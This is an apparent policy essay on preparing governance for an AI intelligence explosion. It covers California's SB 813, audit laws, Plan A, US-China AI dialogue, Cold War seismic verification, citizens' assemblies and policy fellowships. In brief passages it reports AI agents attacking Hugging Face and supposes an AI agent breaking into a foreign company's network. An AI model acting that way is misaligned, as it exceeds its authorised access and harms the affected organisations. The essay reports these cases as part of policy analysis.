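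The link between Hadfield and Clark's paper and California's SB 813 is well documented. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private governance of AI, wrote in its response to the *Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that it was developing a California bill and was inspired by the paper. Hadfield became a senior adviser to Fathom in 2025, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source.

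The first version, from March 2025, offered companies a strong reason to take part. It gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By June 2026 the immunity had gone, and the bill instead created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The final text dropped the commission too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute:

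| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What government sets | Outcomes that private regulators must achieve | Criteria for who counts as a qualified verifier |
| Role of the private bodies | Regulate companies | Assess the risks of AI systems |
| Must companies hire one? | Yes | No |
| When a body can lose its status | When it misses the government's targets | For example, for conflicts of interest, false statements or incompetence |

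The law kept the private bodies and the state's approval of them, but left out most of what would have made the market work. A company gains little by hiring a verifier, except that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence if somebody sues. The state agency has until January 2028 to set its criteria.

This may still be a useful step. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), legislators had repeatedly tried to require outside audits of AI, but California had enacted none of these requirements by July 2026. Business groups had objected that hardly any qualified AI auditors or auditing standards existed. Once California has approved some verifiers, that objection will be weaker, and a later crisis could lead legislators to make audits compulsory.

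The bill's progress also fits Kingdon's model, because both the proposal and the politics changed between the Senate's two votes. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the final one 37 to 0. Removing the commission may have won over some opponents, but OpenAI had also disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in the meantime.

The idea took six years and eight months to go from first publication to law. Lizka and her co-authors guess that the early period has about five years left. An idea first published today that followed the same course would become law after that period had ended, and in a much weaker form.

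### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled he would sign it. The bill requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can see the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

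California will decide who is qualified to audit AI but doesn't make anyone hire an auditor. Illinois would make companies hire auditors and would require them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, would have a federal centre license verification organisations and require large developers to hire one twice a year.

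The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce it. But it took effect without years of legislative work, and a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it harder to argue that a law requiring one is unreasonable.

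### Plans waiting for a crisis

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year account of how the United States could handle advanced AI well until 2040. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed part of the plan, presents it as a plan to have ready. The post cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in crises and depends on the ideas available at the time.

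Plan A centres on an agreement between the United States and China to take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with the rest. The two countries would raise the limit on AI's abilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. For roughly ten years, they would use those systems to work on alignment and most other problems.

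Plan A is far more detailed than the Treasury's ten pages, with over a dozen supplements on topics such as verification and economics. Its political support is harder to assess because the scenario assumes that American leaders make good choices. The plan also depends on monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. If a crisis gave the two presidents three months to reach a deal, they could sign it, but neither could yet check whether the other side was complying. Funding the equipment now may therefore help the plan more than improving its text.

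The writers moved their ideas on dividing up galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that Washington officials would find the subject too strange. This was probably sensible, but it suggests that some post-explosion problems will be hard to include in a proposal that a government might adopt in a hurry.

RAND's researchers are asking narrower questions, according to *Planning and Preparedness*: which practical safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system, and which "no regret" investments would benefit societies even if a new risk never appeared. Such investments have an advantage over Plan A because they are worth making even if no political opportunity arises. The researchers commonly find that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The pandemic supports this finding for tools, but the bank rescue is a partial exception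 for plans, since officials designed its main programme in ten days.

### If AI can write the draft

An AI adviser will probably soon be able to draft the text of any of these proposals in hours, which some people could give as a reason to leave post-explosion problems to future AI. But enacting a proposal can take much longer than drafting it. A model could produce the 1,669 words of SB 813's final version in a minute, while the bill took about 18 months to get from its March 2025 version to the governor's signature.

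Suppose a reform needs six months of drafting, twelve months to win supporters and eighteen months to set up an agency, one after the other. If AI cuts the drafting to a day, the reform still takes about 30 months. AI could also help with the other stages, for example by answering legislators' questions or training new staff. But inspectors would still need a legal right to enter a data centre, and somebody would still have to build the monitoring equipment.

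Early supporters may even become more valuable if AI makes proposals easy to draft. In a crisis, a minister might receive 500 competent proposals in a day, most of them from people with something to gain. A proposal would stand out if civil servants had rehearsed it and critics had spent two years attacking it, or if it came from people who already trusted each other. The minister could use AI to compare the rest, but would first have to decide whose AI to trust.

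This changes what people should do in advance. Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that law should set rules and also create the means of making and applying them, such as registers of advanced models and AI agents. A register takes time to set up and could support whatever rule an AI adviser later recommended. A draft law on the rights of digital minds is easier to replace, so it makes sense to keep the draft short and spend the time finding out which agency would enforce it.

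### Bad proposals can be ready too

A moment of political opportunity also helps people with bad proposals. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, an official who has long hoped to put all advanced AI under one person's command may have a draft proposal ready.

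Whether this is a reason to prepare more proposals or fewer depends on what the government would otherwise do. Suppose a new proposal has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, for an average gain of 2 units. If the government would otherwise do nothing, preparing the proposal is barely worthwhile. If it would otherwise adopt a plan that does 10 units of harm, replacing that plan gains 12 units on average. The case for preparing is therefore strongest where bad plans are already circulating, as they probably are for military AI, and weakest where nobody is likely to act.

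While they wait for a political opening, drafters can make a proposal safer by asking opponents to look for ways to abuse it and by adding an expiry date, since rules often outlast the reasons for them. They can also withdraw the proposal if they change their minds, though a minister acting quickly may still use the old version.

Some post-explosion problems may never produce a crisis that creates an opening for reform. A failed coup would cause alarm while there was still time to act, but a successful one would immediately end the chance to respond. The first sign of trouble in space might be a claim that no other country is strong enough to reverse. Digital minds might suffer without anybody noticing. For these problems, advocates would do better to aim for predictable opportunities, such as the renewal of a defence contract or the scheduled review of an AI law, than to wait for a disaster.

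## Trust, legitimacy and relationships that take years to build

By 2031 an AI adviser may be able to write an excellent treaty on space resources overnight. The American president would still have to judge whether China would keep it, and the adviser can't create a ten-year record of China keeping smaller promises. Voters might also reject a treaty that nobody had asked them about. If governments need this record and the consent of voters, people have to start working on both early, even if AI later makes every early draft of the treaty obsolete.

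One government trusts another when it expects the other to keep a promise even if the other could gain by breaking it. A decision is legitimate when the people it affects accept that whoever made it had the right to, even if they wanted a different outcome. Trust and legitimacy can exist separately. The United States could trust China to keep a treaty without accepting that China has any right to govern Americans, and voters whose candidate loses an election can accept the winner's authority without trusting the winner to keep promises.

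Legitimacy takes time because it usually comes from an open procedure, in which people hear that a decision is coming, object to it, get an answer and have a way to appeal. An election can confer legitimacy in one night because the losers accepted the rules long before. A new body that allocated star systems, or ruled on which digital minds have rights, would start without that acceptance.

### How kept promises build trust

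Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is reliable and always keeps its promises. An unreliable rival would still keep a small promise 80% of the time, because breaking it is rarely worth the trouble. After the government has seen n small promises kept, the chance that the rival is reliable is:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

One kept promise raises the chance to 56%, five raise it to 75% and ten to 90%. If the two sides meet twice a year and each meeting tests one promise, reaching 90% takes five years.

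Keeping a promise that requires a sacrifice builds trust faster than keeping a small one. If an unreliable rival would keep such a promise only 20% of the time, seeing it kept once raises the chance that the rival is reliable from 50% to 83%, about as much as seeing seven small promises kept. So trust doesn't always take years to build, but one side has to be willing to give up something valuable where the other can see it.

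In the model, a good record can also mislead. A patient rival might keep every small promise in order to break the one that matters, in which case its record gives no information about whether it can be trusted. This is a serious problem for a deal to share power after an intelligence explosion, because the winner would be far more tempted to break that deal than it was to break any earlier promise.

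### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s a few scientists arranged a visible gesture that required sacrifice between the United States and the Soviet Union, which distrusted each other. A 1963 treaty had banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Underground tests stayed legal because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States demanded, according to an account that the physicist Thomas Cochran co-wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

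Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group. Participants recall in Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that American and Soviet physicists began talking about arms control in the early 1980s, when tension was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

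Cochran was already pressing for a joint project, and the seismologist Charles Archambeau had worked out how clusters of stations around the test sites could verify a halt to testing. So when Velikhov made his offer, the people who received it already had an organisation and a design for the monitoring. About seven months after the offer, on 28 May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three monitoring stations around each country's main test site.

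The first station was running on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. On the same date, the Soviet leadership instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the government supported the agreement the scientists had signed six weeks earlier (*On building seismic stations*, 1986).

In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC expected the permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions of only a few tons on the test site. The legal limit for a test was 150,000 tons. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were.

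Neither government trusted the project completely. When the first Americans arrived, Moscow had not decided whether they could keep measuring if Soviet tests resumed, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. When the tests did resume in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device. The seismologists did not accept, so the NRDC planned to choose and run the Nevada stations without them.

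The project cost the NRDC an estimated $2.4 million in its first year, which made it the largest single initiative in the group's history. It depended on a handful of people. Cochran said in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Velikhov was too busy to run it, so Mikhail Gokhberg, a senior scientist in Moscow, did most of the daily work.

### Do such contacts cause a thaw or follow one?

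Historians disagree about how much any of this mattered. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and doctors made an important contribution to arms control on the Soviet side. Many observers think these networks had negligible influence and credit Reagan alone. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses as conservative mythology the story that Reagan's hard line was the vital element.

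Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* (the Soviet-American project), go further and credit the seismic work with restarting stalled negotiations on testing. They add that it showed that American accusations of oversized Soviet tests were mistaken. Shock waves travel more efficiently through the rock around Semipalatinsk than through the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look bigger in distant recordings than it was.

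The effect on American policy was smaller. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests, and the NRDC thought its project had helped persuade key moderates. Congress dropped the measure that autumn in negotiations between the two chambers, and the United States kept testing until 1992.

The history of Pugwash supports the sceptics. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War founded this series of private conferences in 1957, four years after Stalin's death had made such meetings possible. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed automatic seismic stations on each other's territory, much the same idea that the NRDC carried out 24 years later. The two governments discussed the proposal but still failed to agree on underground tests. The situation had changed by 1986 mainly because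 the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted a deal.

So these contacts probably did not create Gorbachev's willingness, but they seem to have affected how much came of it. Velikhov's offer might have produced nothing if he had made it to a stranger, or if the American government, which did not want the moratorium, had been the only possible partner. Like draft proposals, relationships are most useful if they exist before the political opportunity arrives.

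### The United States and China

American and Chinese experts have been holding talks about AI for years, some of them between scientists. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement was not binding, and by 2026 American companies were publishing figures on how much of their AI research was being done by AI.

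Other conversations are closer to government, such as "Track Two" talks, private meetings in which experts and former officials, speaking for themselves, discuss what their governments might accept. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features a participant who has attended one such dialogue, on AI and national security, for seven years.

Some evidence suggests that Track Two talks lead to official agreements. In 2022, China cut off direct talks between its military and the US military. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the Americans used Track Two meetings to try out ideas for resuming the military talks before negotiating formally. In 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart them. The retired general Jack Shanahan told KPBS that the two presidents' 2024 agreement to keep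 humans in control of nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Beran and Shanahan were both involved in Track Two talks, so they may overrate them, but Beran is describing something she did herself.

The evidence that unofficial talks contributed to the agreement of September 2026 is weaker, because most of the visible steps were official. Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May to begin a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Officials held a first round during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after the presidents met in Washington, the two governments announced a further round for November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Earlier private meetings may have shaped what officials asked for, but nobody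 involved seems to have said so publicly.

The United States and China used different names for their dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese text that calls it an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless unless one side later claims that the dialogue doesn't cover an incident involving an ordinary AI system.

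Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

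Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI. By 28 November there appeared to be no public report that the dialogue's promised November round had taken place. After the summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

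A promise that nobody can check does little to build trust, because the other side never sees it kept. The incident channel could build more. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network and Washington reported it before China had noticed, China would see the United States keep a promise to its own disadvantage. A low threshold for reporting may also help, because the two sides could exchange ten minor warnings a year instead of waiting a decade for a major one. Each warning might reveal something about a country's systems, though, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

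Distrust already affects how the United States and China respond to each other's ideas. When American AI companies called for a global slowdown in September, the proposal was poorly received in China, KPBS reported. A slowdown might be in China's interest, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to suspect a trick when the leading country's companies propose it.

### When the people change

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump has about two years left in office. If an intelligence explosion begins in 2030, this friendship will be of little use unless other people have turned it into ties that outlast his presidency.

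The first official US–China dialogue on AI shows how quickly such work can lapse. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where one official from the State Department and one from the National Security Council led the American side, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Biden left office eight months later. Little cooperation followed his pledge with Xi on nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In 2026 the Treasury secretary announced a new dialogue.

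Lower-ranking officials leave their posts too. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that two counterparts are both still in place after three years is (0.8 × 0.8)³, or about 26%. A relationship between two officials that starts in 2026 is therefore unlikely to survive until 2031 without further support. It might last if deputies attend the meetings and both sides keep a written record of what they promised.

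A regular schedule can also help. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that they met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. The arrangement has outlasted several presidents in both countries. But China suspended it from August 2022 to April 2024, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Both sides therefore lost it during a crisis, when they most needed it, and the AI incident channel could fail in the same way.

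### Asking the public

One way to begin seeking public consent is to hold a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen to resemble the population hear evidence and then vote. In 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester commissioned two small assemblies on AI, called citizens' juries. The 36 jurors spent five days questioning experts and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants and deciding which offenders to send for rehabilitation. For each use, they weighed an accurate system that couldn't explain its decisions against less accurate ones that could.

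The jurors put accuracy first in medicine but valued an explanation at least as highly as accuracy for jobs and criminal justice. The regulator drew on these findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

A good AI model could probably predict such a jury's vote in seconds, at almost no cost. But a rejected job applicant has much more reason to accept a rule that ordinary people chose after hearing the arguments than one that a model predicted they would choose.

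Thirty-six people can't consent on behalf of a country, however, and most of the British public never heard of them. When Ireland considered changing its abortion law, it also held a referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens took up the subject in November 2016, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018. The process took 18 months, and people spent most of that time hearing one another and making up their minds.

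### Whether AI can supply trust or consent

AI may shorten this process by helping people find common ground. In April and May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine". Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted statements the group might agree on, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

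The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026), and about 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards, though the revised statements tended to give minority views too much weight. The language model was weak by today's standards, so AI's skill at writing such statements is probably not the main obstacle now.

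The main obstacle is people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. They must also be willing to take part, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who objects to the aim itself, arguing that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine the free exchange that deliberation is for.

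If people are slow to agree, AI could try to persuade them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-argued debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A government with such a system might win a referendum on a space treaty within weeks.

Persuading people is different from having authority they accept. Such authority matters most for those who remain unpersuaded, because they have to go along with the decision anyway. Very strong persuasion could even make consent less meaningful. Suppose an AI system could win 60% support for a treaty that divides space equally and also 60% for one that gives it all to the country that arrives first. The result would depend on who controlled the system rather than on what voters wanted. Opponents would have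 good reason to reject it, even if everything the system told voters was true.

AI looks more promising for reducing the need for trust. Verification lets a government rely on evidence of what its rival is doing, as the seismometers did, instead of guessing its intentions. But that evidence is often secret. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using an AI model as a trusted go-between. It would examine private information from both sides, give only the kind of answer both sides had agreed to, and keep no memory of the rest. Two countries could show such a model their data-centre records and learn only whether either had broken a limit on AI training.

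Both governments would still have to trust the model. A hidden flaw could make it leak secrets or overlook one side's violations, and each country would suspect the other of having planted one. They could reduce this suspicion by building the model together, letting both sides' engineers attack it and trying it first on something unimportant. A few years of correct answers would then give the model a track record. But each time engineers replaced it with a better version, the governments would have to decide how much of that record still applied.

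## Trained people in the right positions

Someone in each government would have to judge every new version of that AI go-between. An official with years of experience in arms control or AI would do this better than one who had only read briefings. The most lasting result of early work on post-explosion problems may therefore be the people it trains. A diplomat who spent two years drafting a treaty would still know which clauses rivals will fight over, even after AI writes a better draft.

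Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence*, arguing that the supporters and donors he wanted to recruit could switch to new priorities as these became clear. He thought it could be worth giving up some early technical progress to recruit people who cared about safety and the truth, since they would attract others like themselves.

### Judging, delegating and holding office

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want more people to understand the problems now so that they need less time to catch up when decisions have to be made. Suppose an AI adviser tells a minister to accept, within three hours, a deal on data centre inspections. An official who has worked on inspections can immediately ask whether the deal covers small sites. AI could teach a newcomer the basics in an hour, but the newcomer would be learning from the adviser whose advice he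 is supposed to judge.

Experience also helps people delegate research, a point that a reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* made by comparing delegating to hiring. Someone new to the subject might ask an AI system which safeguards will fail as governments adopt AI. Someone who has studied the question for a year might ask which of the tax authority's legal checks depend on an employee refusing an order, and would notice if the answer left out an obvious check.

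Suppose AI writes 100 reports on protecting digital minds, and 20 contain a serious mistake. A newcomer who spots 30% of the mistakes will miss 14, while an experienced researcher who spots 80% will miss 4. If each report takes a day to check, ten people will need ten weeks to check 500. AI reviewers could speed this up, but in Kirgis and colleagues' tests the agents mostly responded to AI criticism by adding caveats, so someone still has to know when to reject a report.

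People can practise this now. Before delegating a question, they can write down what a good answer would contain and what would show that an answer was wrong. They can also include a few questions whose answers they already know.

Trained people can also matter simply by being in office when the explosion begins. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, report that the US federal government takes an average of 98 days to hire someone. A government that started looking for experts after the explosion began would hire many of them too late.

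### Marshall's teaching at Fort Benning

The US Army's Infantry School at Fort Benning, Georgia, is an example of preparing people instead of plans. George Marshall, who later led the army during the Second World War, ran the school's teaching from November 1927 to June 1932. He wanted officers who could cope with almost any battle, whereas the war games at the Naval War College tested a plan for war against Japan. His biographer Forrest Pogue, in the Marshall Foundation's *Marshall's Men* (2014), finds no evidence that Marshall foresaw how tanks and aircraft would change the next war.

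Marshall had seen how the old teaching affected people. During an exercise in China, he found an officer stuck on a canal bank, trying to draft a written order for just seventy men. The officer, who had graduated first in his class at Benning, couldn't fit the order to the few details on his map, and the exercise petered out while he tried.

Marshall thought that the school's tactical problems gave students far too much information about the enemy. They also told students when to make a decision, although in battle the timing is often harder than the decision itself. He made several changes:

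- Students worked with road maps, foreign maps and maps that were out of date.
- Instructors could no longer read out their lectures, which an editorial office had previously checked against official doctrine.
- If a student's answer contradicted the official one but showed independent thought, the whole class got to see it.
- The staff cut the supply manual from 120 pages to 12, and the field demonstration from three days to half a day, because hastily trained civilians would have to use the system in a war.

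He also increased the tactics instruction in the course for company officers from 221 hours when he arrived to 400 when he left, according to Isegoria's *The Benning Revolution* (2013).

In a 1930 military exercise, the intelligence reports briefly mentioned enemy tanks, and hardly anyone paid attention. The tanks then came out of a wood behind a smokescreen and caught the attackers in the open while they were crossing a river. Many soldiers threw down their rifles and ran, and the officers had to rally them without any preparation. Matthew Ridgway, then a captain and later a famous general, thought that such practice taught people to make sound decisions almost instantly. An exercise for officials could imitate the overlooked tank report by hiding one alarming sentence in a long briefing from an AI adviser.

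### How much the school explains

Pogue counts 150 students and 50 instructors from Marshall's years who became generals in the Second World War. The Marshall Foundation (2015) repeats the total of 200 but credits Pogue, so it isn't independent confirmation. The historian Wheeler (2010) says Marshall promoted the 200 to command divisions, corps and armies, which is probably an exaggeration because many generals ran staffs, supplies or training instead.

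The figure alone doesn't show whether Marshall's students did unusually well. In 1938 the army had fewer than 14,000 officers, and by 1945 it had grown to more than eight million people, so it needed many new generals. Career infantry officers also normally took courses at Benning at some point. To judge the figure, we would need to know how many students passed through in Marshall's years there and how many from earlier years became generals.

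*U.S. Army World War II Corps Commanders* (Berlin, 1989) offers a better test. A corps was a group of divisions, and 34 men commanded one in combat. Berlin names seven who had studied or taught under Marshall at Benning, though his list may be incomplete. But 33 of the 34 had attended the army's staff school at Fort Leavenworth, where one instructor, Troy Middleton, taught 17 of them. Those 17 aren't known as "Middleton's men", and the obvious difference is that Middleton, unlike Marshall, didn't become head of the army.

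George Marshall became US Army Chief of Staff on 1 September 1939. Kingseed (2009) describes how he helped obtain a law that let him retire hundreds of older officers and promote younger officers ahead of more senior ones. Marshall kept a "black book" of officers to promote and officers never to promote. James Van Fleet rose slowly because Marshall had confused him with a less able man who had a similar name. Once this was cleared up, Van Fleet advanced quickly. His training was the same before and after, so it can't explain the change.

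Some of the most important officers Marshall chose had not been at Benning with him. Dwight Eisenhower never taught there, although Marshall had wanted him to. Marshall had known Lesley McNair, who trained the wartime army, since the First World War. McNair recommended Jacob Devers, who commanded an army group in France. McNair also gave Marshall lists of officers to remove or promote, according to the Marshall Foundation's *The Power to Lead* (2014).

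The school may still have made its officers better at their jobs. None of Berlin's seven Benning men lost his command for poor results, though two gave up their corps because of illness. Superiors removed five of the other 27 commanders at least partly because of their performance. This is only weak evidence for the training, because if the five removals had fallen at random among all 34 commanders, there would still have been about a 29% chance that none of the seven would have been removed.

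Marshall's later power therefore explains much about which officers rose. The school's clearest contribution was to let him watch many officers at work for almost five years, so he knew many of the people he could choose from in 1940. A fellowship in AI policy could be useful in the same way, even if it taught very little, as long as someone who had watched the fellows at work was later able to appoint them.

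### What policy fellowships achieve

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in the US government and think tanks. According to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) includes Horizon's claim that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

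These numbers show that Horizon can find jobs for people, but applicants to a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and many would have got there without one. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, relied on interviews with fellows and people in the policy world to assess the programme. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it recommends Horizon but concedes that it is "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers. No published evaluation of an AI policy fellowship appears to use a comparison group.

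Linos and colleagues followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American fellowship programmes, none of them about AI. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but had not become fellows. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years. Even so, 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point.

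If Horizon's fellowship had the same effect, about 35 of those 115 people would be in government a year later who otherwise wouldn't be. The real number could be quite different, because many fellows go to think tanks and because AI specialists can earn far more elsewhere. The comparison also measures only where people work, not whether they made better decisions than whoever would have had the job instead.

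Programmes that bring technologists into the federal government for a year or two seem to keep fewer of them. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* reports that about 20% of their fellows were selling to the government within two years. That isn't necessarily a failure, since former officials may build better tools for the government, but they no longer take part in its decisions.

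There is even less evidence about whether government AI institutes affect decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and companies have let it test models before release. Most governments have much less AI expertise, but no one seems to have studied whether British ministers would have decided differently without the institute.

### The shrinking influence of machine-learning staff

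People who build AI have had considerable power over their employers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within five days. The second case shows that this power can also weaken oversight, because the employees overruled the board that was supposed to supervise Altman.

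This power depends on how much a company would lose without its staff. If AI systems alone could keep research going at 20% of its normal speed, the company would lose 4.8 months of progress in a six-month strike. If they could keep it going at 90%, it would lose about 18 days. The researchers' union that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would have to form before AI reaches that point, and the increase in the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic suggests that there may not be much time left.

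Staff who know about a secret plan can also report it. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people know, that chance falls to about 40%.

Placing careful people in research teams is therefore a poor long-term strategy if they plan to use their influence during the explosion. They could use that influence earlier to secure safeguards that don't depend on a future strike, such as legal protection for whistleblowers or an outside body's right to inspect the company's internal use of AI.

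### Knowledge and posts that may not last

Technical expertise would age quickly. Suppose a tenth of what a specialist knows about AI goes out of date in a year of normal progress. After a year of progress at ten times the normal speed, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, would still be current. Knowledge of how a ministry makes decisions should last longer, because ministries change more slowly than AI models. The habits that Marshall taught should also last longer, such as acting on a bad map and noticing when a good decision would come too late.

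Posts can disappear as well. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the four that Linos and colleagues studied. One person quoted in Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) feared that talented people would go elsewhere and that rebuilding would be much harder than destroying. That January, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies, in one night. In June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a mission friendlier to industry.

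A person can also keep a post that no longer matters. If a president can send orders directly to AI systems, an official who used to pass those orders on can no longer slow them down. Posts with their own legal powers are safer. A federal judge can block an order and serves for life. The head of Congress's audit office serves for 15 years, and only Congress can dismiss them. But long terms also protect bad appointees, and legal powers are useful only while the government obeys the law.

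Training can also make people defend the wrong ideas. Marshall thought the officer on the canal bank was no fool, but had learned "an absurd system" better than anybody else in his class. Someone who has spent five years designing a treaty on space resources may likewise resist an AI adviser's sound argument that the treaty is unnecessary. Fellowships could reduce this risk by making people argue against their own proposals and by recruiting from groups that disagree. Marshall's own remedy had a drawback, since some officers thought he admired new ideas even when they were unsound.

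The safest investment is probably in people who can frame a question precisely, find the error in a plausible answer and explain it to a busy minister. They would be most useful in courts, legislatures, audit offices and the departments that buy AI for the government. Preferably they would be spread across several of these, so that one leader can't dismiss them all. Specialists in the details of current models are still useful for decisions in the next year or two, but a government that hires them for decisions in 2031 will have to keep retraining them.
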